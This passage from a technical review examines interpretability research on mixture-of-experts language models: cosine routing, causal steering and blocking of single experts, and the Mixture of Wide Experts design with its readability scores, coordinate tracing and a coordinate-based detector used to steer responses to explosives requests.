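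This makes the score easier to describe, but the difference from an ordinary router is small. The length of $h$ is the same for every expert, so it doesn't affect which experts are chosen. The ranking changes only because the lengths of the experts' vectors are left out. Anchors also have no names, so researchers still have to look at the tokens closest to an anchor to find out what it stands for, as they would with an ordinary router.

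Ternovtsii and Bilak tested the effect directly by training matched models with 256 experts in each of four layers. Cosine routing had slightly higher perplexity than ordinary routing under one training schedule (12.57 against 12.45) and slightly lower under another (12.52 against 12.57). Three language models then rated the coherence of the most characteristic tokens for nearly all 2,048 experts in one matched pair. The cosine model's average was 0.12 to 0.18 points higher on a ten-point scale, which was not statistically significant. Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that the training recipe affects specialization more than the type of router does. The recipe starts with one expert per token, later uses four, and penalizes uneven traffic across experts.

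Their worked example also shows that a routing score can be clear without explaining the router's choice. In the sentence "The film was released in December 1995 and received positive reviews", the router sent "film" to an expert whose top tokens include "film" and "movie", with a weight of 0.95. But it sent "positive" mainly to an expert whose top tokens are "is", "Bell" and "Mah". It chose that expert because its anchor was the closest, but a reader learns very little from that.

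Similarity scores also don't show what an expert does after the router chooses it. Each of these experts is a two-layer network, and Ternovtsii and Bilak state that its computation remains opaque. A reader who knows that "film" went to the film expert doesn't know whether that expert makes words about actors more likely, marks the subject of the sentence or does almost nothing.

### Changing experts to test their labels

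Ternovtsii and Bilak addressed this gap in a second study, *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (April 2026), by reducing each expert to a single neuron, as in PEER. Their models have eight layers of 1,024 experts. The router maps every token to a point in a 64-dimensional space and uses cosine similarity to compare it with each expert's centroid, which plays the same role as an anchor.

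They labeled each expert by finding the ten tokens its output direction favors most. One expert favors "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another favors London, Paris, Berlin and Rome. By their count, about 15 percent of the 8,192 experts are clear specialists. Another 8 percent read one kind of thing and write another, 12 percent absorb very common tokens and text-processing artifacts, and the other 65 percent are moderately polysemantic. They still call the experts "monosemantic by construction". Each expert is a single neuron that writes only one direction, but that direction can favor several unrelated concepts.

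The study then tested some of the labels by changing the experts or the routing.

| Intervention | Effect |
|---|---|
| Steer the router toward an expert for time words | Probability of time words rose by 321% (median of 44 prompts) |
| Steer the router toward an expert for places | Probability of place words rose by 56% (median of 39 prompts) |
| Block one expert for time words | Probability of time words fell by 34% |
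| Block one expert for places | Probability of place words fell by 23% |
| Block one expert for numbers, or one for connecting words | Almost no change |
| Rewrite the output direction of an expert for places | Probability of place words fell by 46% |
| Remove one expert after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" | Probability of "brain" fell from 15.6% to 3.9% |

These results show that one very small expert can have a large effect on particular words. The causal evidence is better than that for most labels given to experts, but some of the tests are weaker than they look.

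Steering adds the target expert's centroid to the token's position in the routing space and rescales the result. At the strength used here, the new position lies about halfway between the token's original position and the centroid, if the two vectors have the same length. Every expert near that point becomes more likely to run, not just the target. Ternovtsii and Bilak saw the consequences when they steered toward two experts at once. Steering toward an expert for time words alone raised the probability of those words by 567 percent. The increase was only 41 percent when the second target was in the same layer, but 513 percent when it was in another layer.

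The control for blocking is also weak. Blocking a randomly chosen expert had no effect, but only about 12 of a layer's 1,024 experts run on each token, so a random one would rarely have been running anyway. A fairer control would block a different expert that was running. Blocking the experts for numbers and connecting words probably had no effect because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts.

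Steering worked to a similar degree in models with ordinary linear routers. Ternovtsii and Bilak therefore claim only that cosine routing makes experts easier to find, because people can inspect the centroids without running text through the model. But they took their labels from the experts' output directions, and single-neuron experts have these with any router. The models have about 80 million parameters and were trained only on Wikipedia articles. Steering effects for other categories were often much smaller, such as 20 percent for military words and 3 percent for social words.

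### A separate place to write for each expert

Even when experts have distinct jobs, an ordinary MoE layer adds their outputs together, so one expert's contribution can hide another's.

Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, prevent this with a rule about writing. Each expert still reads the token's whole vector, but it can write only to its own fixed set of coordinates, where a coordinate is one entry of the layer's output vector. If $S_e$ is the set that belongs to expert $e$, the output there is

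$$y_{S_e} = \begin{cases} \alpha_e(x)\,u_e(x) & \text{if expert } e \text{ is selected},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\alpha_e(x)$ is the routing weight and $u_e(x)$ is the expert's output. No two experts share a coordinate, so they can't cancel or obscure each other within a layer. Attention and later layers can still mix the coordinates.

In their language models, the vector has 768 coordinates and each layer has 768 experts, one for each coordinate. Each expert takes 768 numbers as input, computes eight neurons and returns one number. The router selects 38 experts for each token, so a feed-forward layer changes at most 38 of the token's coordinates and leaves at least 730 unchanged.

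Mankash and colleagues first tried the rule, MoWE for short, on an artificial task with known answers. Each example has one of 32 hidden causes, which makes certain bits likely to turn on. The model receives 256 noisy bits and must predict 128 others that depend on the same cause, so it has to infer the cause without being told it. The routed models had 32 experts and ran four of them on each example. In the MoWE version, each expert had its own four of 128 coordinates.

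A dense model, a standard MoE model and a MoWE model all predicted 97.8 percent of the bits correctly. Knowing which experts ran gave about as much information about the cause in the standard MoE model (2.97 nats) as in MoWE (3.01), out of a possible 3.47. The models differed in their outputs. The researchers measured how strongly each output coordinate was associated with each cause, and what share of the total belonged to the strongest one. This share, which is 0.25 if four causes contribute equally, was higher in MoWE than in either of the other models. Removing one expert's coordinates also damaged predictions for fewer causes in MoWE than in the standard MoE model.

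On this task, standard routing sorted the examples by cause but did not give each cause its own place in the output. Interference between experts may not be the main reason, because the measured overlap between experts' outputs was only about 0.01 in the standard model. Those outputs may have pointed in fairly distinct directions that didn't line up with the coordinates.

### What the readability scores compare

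The main experiment trained two 19-layer language models of each kind on 10 billion tokens of scientific text and code. Cross-entropy is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. For readability, a language model described each coordinate from 20 passages that strongly activated it, then rated how well the description fitted 20 new ones. A vague description fits almost anything, so the researchers also rated descriptions borrowed from other coordinates. If the right description scores $r$ and a borrowed one scores $q$, then

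$$\text{specificity} = \frac{r - q}{1 - q}.$$

Before this correction, the standard MoE model's descriptions had the highest score of the three models, 0.630. But borrowed descriptions scored 0.495, so the model's specificity was only 0.268.

| | Dense | MoWE | Standard MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 103.5 million | 274.2 million | 363.7 million |
| Cross-entropy | 2.452 | 2.417 | 2.22 |
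| Specificity of output coordinates | 0.375 | 0.523 | 0.268 |
| The same after a random rotation | 0.375 | 0.384 | 0.289 |
| Specificity of SAE features | 0.489 | 0.556 | none trained |

The models used nearly the same computation per token but differed in total size. MoWE beat the dense model by 0.035 with 2.6 times as many parameters. The standard MoE model beat the dense one by 0.232, so the restriction on writing removed about 85 percent of the benefit of routing. Part of the gap between MoWE and the standard model may be due to size, since the standard model had a third more parameters and used 3 percent more computation. Still, a developer who wants the best predictions would have little reason to choose MoWE.

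The low score for standard MoE and the evidence that neurons inside experts respond to fewer concepts can both be true, because they concern different parts of the computation. Probing studies measure neurons before an expert combines them into its output, while the score applies to coordinates of the layer's output. Each coordinate is a weighted sum over all the active neurons, which in this standard MoE model are 304 neurons from 38 experts, and the next token may use a different set. A coordinate could therefore be hard to describe even if every neuron contributing to it were easy to describe.

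The rotation test supports this reading. A random rotation replaces the coordinates with arbitrary directions and keeps all the information. It made almost no difference to the dense and standard MoE models, so their coordinates were no more meaningful than arbitrary directions to begin with. It lowered MoWE's score from 0.523 to 0.384, so training did give MoWE's own coordinates a special role. The result for standard MoE is a warning against reading its output one coordinate at a time, not evidence that routing makes neurons or experts less clear. (A smaller experiment, with 100 coordinates from one layer, also put standard MoE below dense, at 0.193 against 0.388.)

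The comparison also favors MoWE because each of its coordinates is the output of a single expert that runs on about 5 percent of tokens. Such a coordinate is more like an expert than like a coordinate in the other models. A fairer test would score the standard model's 768 experts in the same way, using the passages where each contributes most. If they also reached about 0.5, the rule would have changed where readable information appears without changing the amount.

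SAEs narrow MoWE's lead. Mankash and colleagues trained SAEs with 12,288 features on the layer outputs of the dense and MoWE models. The dense model's SAE features scored 0.489, close enough to the score of MoWE's plain coordinates that the difference could be chance. MoWE thus scores about as well without an SAE as the dense model does with one, and its own SAE raises its score to 0.556. The most useful comparison for developers is missing because there is no SAE for the standard MoE model. If one scored around 0.5, people could have that model's predictions, the best of the three, along with readable features, though the SAE would introduce reconstruction errors.

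All of these scores come from one trained model of each kind and from a single language model as judge.

### Tracing and steering with coordinates

Mankash and colleagues also used the coordinates to study a single prediction. Given "A right angle is 90", MoWE predicts "degrees" with a probability of 0.715. They traced four coordinates in successive layers, with labels such as "measurement numbers", and found that removing each one weakened the next. Removing all four lowered the logit for "degrees" by 1.79, while 95 percent of random sets of four active coordinates from the same layers lowered it by less than 0.15.

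However, the probability of "degrees" fell only to 0.670, whereas it would have fallen to about 0.30 if the other logits had stayed the same. Competing tokens must therefore have shared most of the drop in its logit, and its advantage over all of them together shrank by only about 0.2. The four coordinates seem to have an important effect at that point in the sentence, but most of that effect is not specific to "degrees".

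In another test, they took the seven largest positive coordinate values from the angle prompt, multiplied them by 1.5 and added them while the model processed "A rectangle has four". "Degrees" rose from 166th place to first, with a probability of about 0.10, and the probability of the correct answer, "sides", fell from 0.23 to 0.007. None of 500 random sets of coordinates had this effect. The researchers chose the prompts, coordinates and strength while building the example, so the test shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

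In the last, more systematic test, a detector read 15 MoWE coordinates to flag requests about making explosives. It caught 99 of 100 such requests and wrongly flagged 8 of 100 harmless ones with matching wording. A detector for the dense model used 28 coordinates, caught 86 and wrongly flagged 1. When the MoWE detector flagged a dangerous request, the researchers added seven stored values to the model's coordinates. This changed the next token after "I am" to "not" in all 99 cases. The same procedure had no effect on the dense model.

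The test shows that MoWE can be steered through a few identifiable numbers, but it doesn't show that the dense model is hard to steer. Information in a dense model is usually spread over many coordinates, so a limit of seven is a severe handicap, and a direction that used all the coordinates might have worked. Nobody has checked whether the full answers that begin with "I am not" are refusals.
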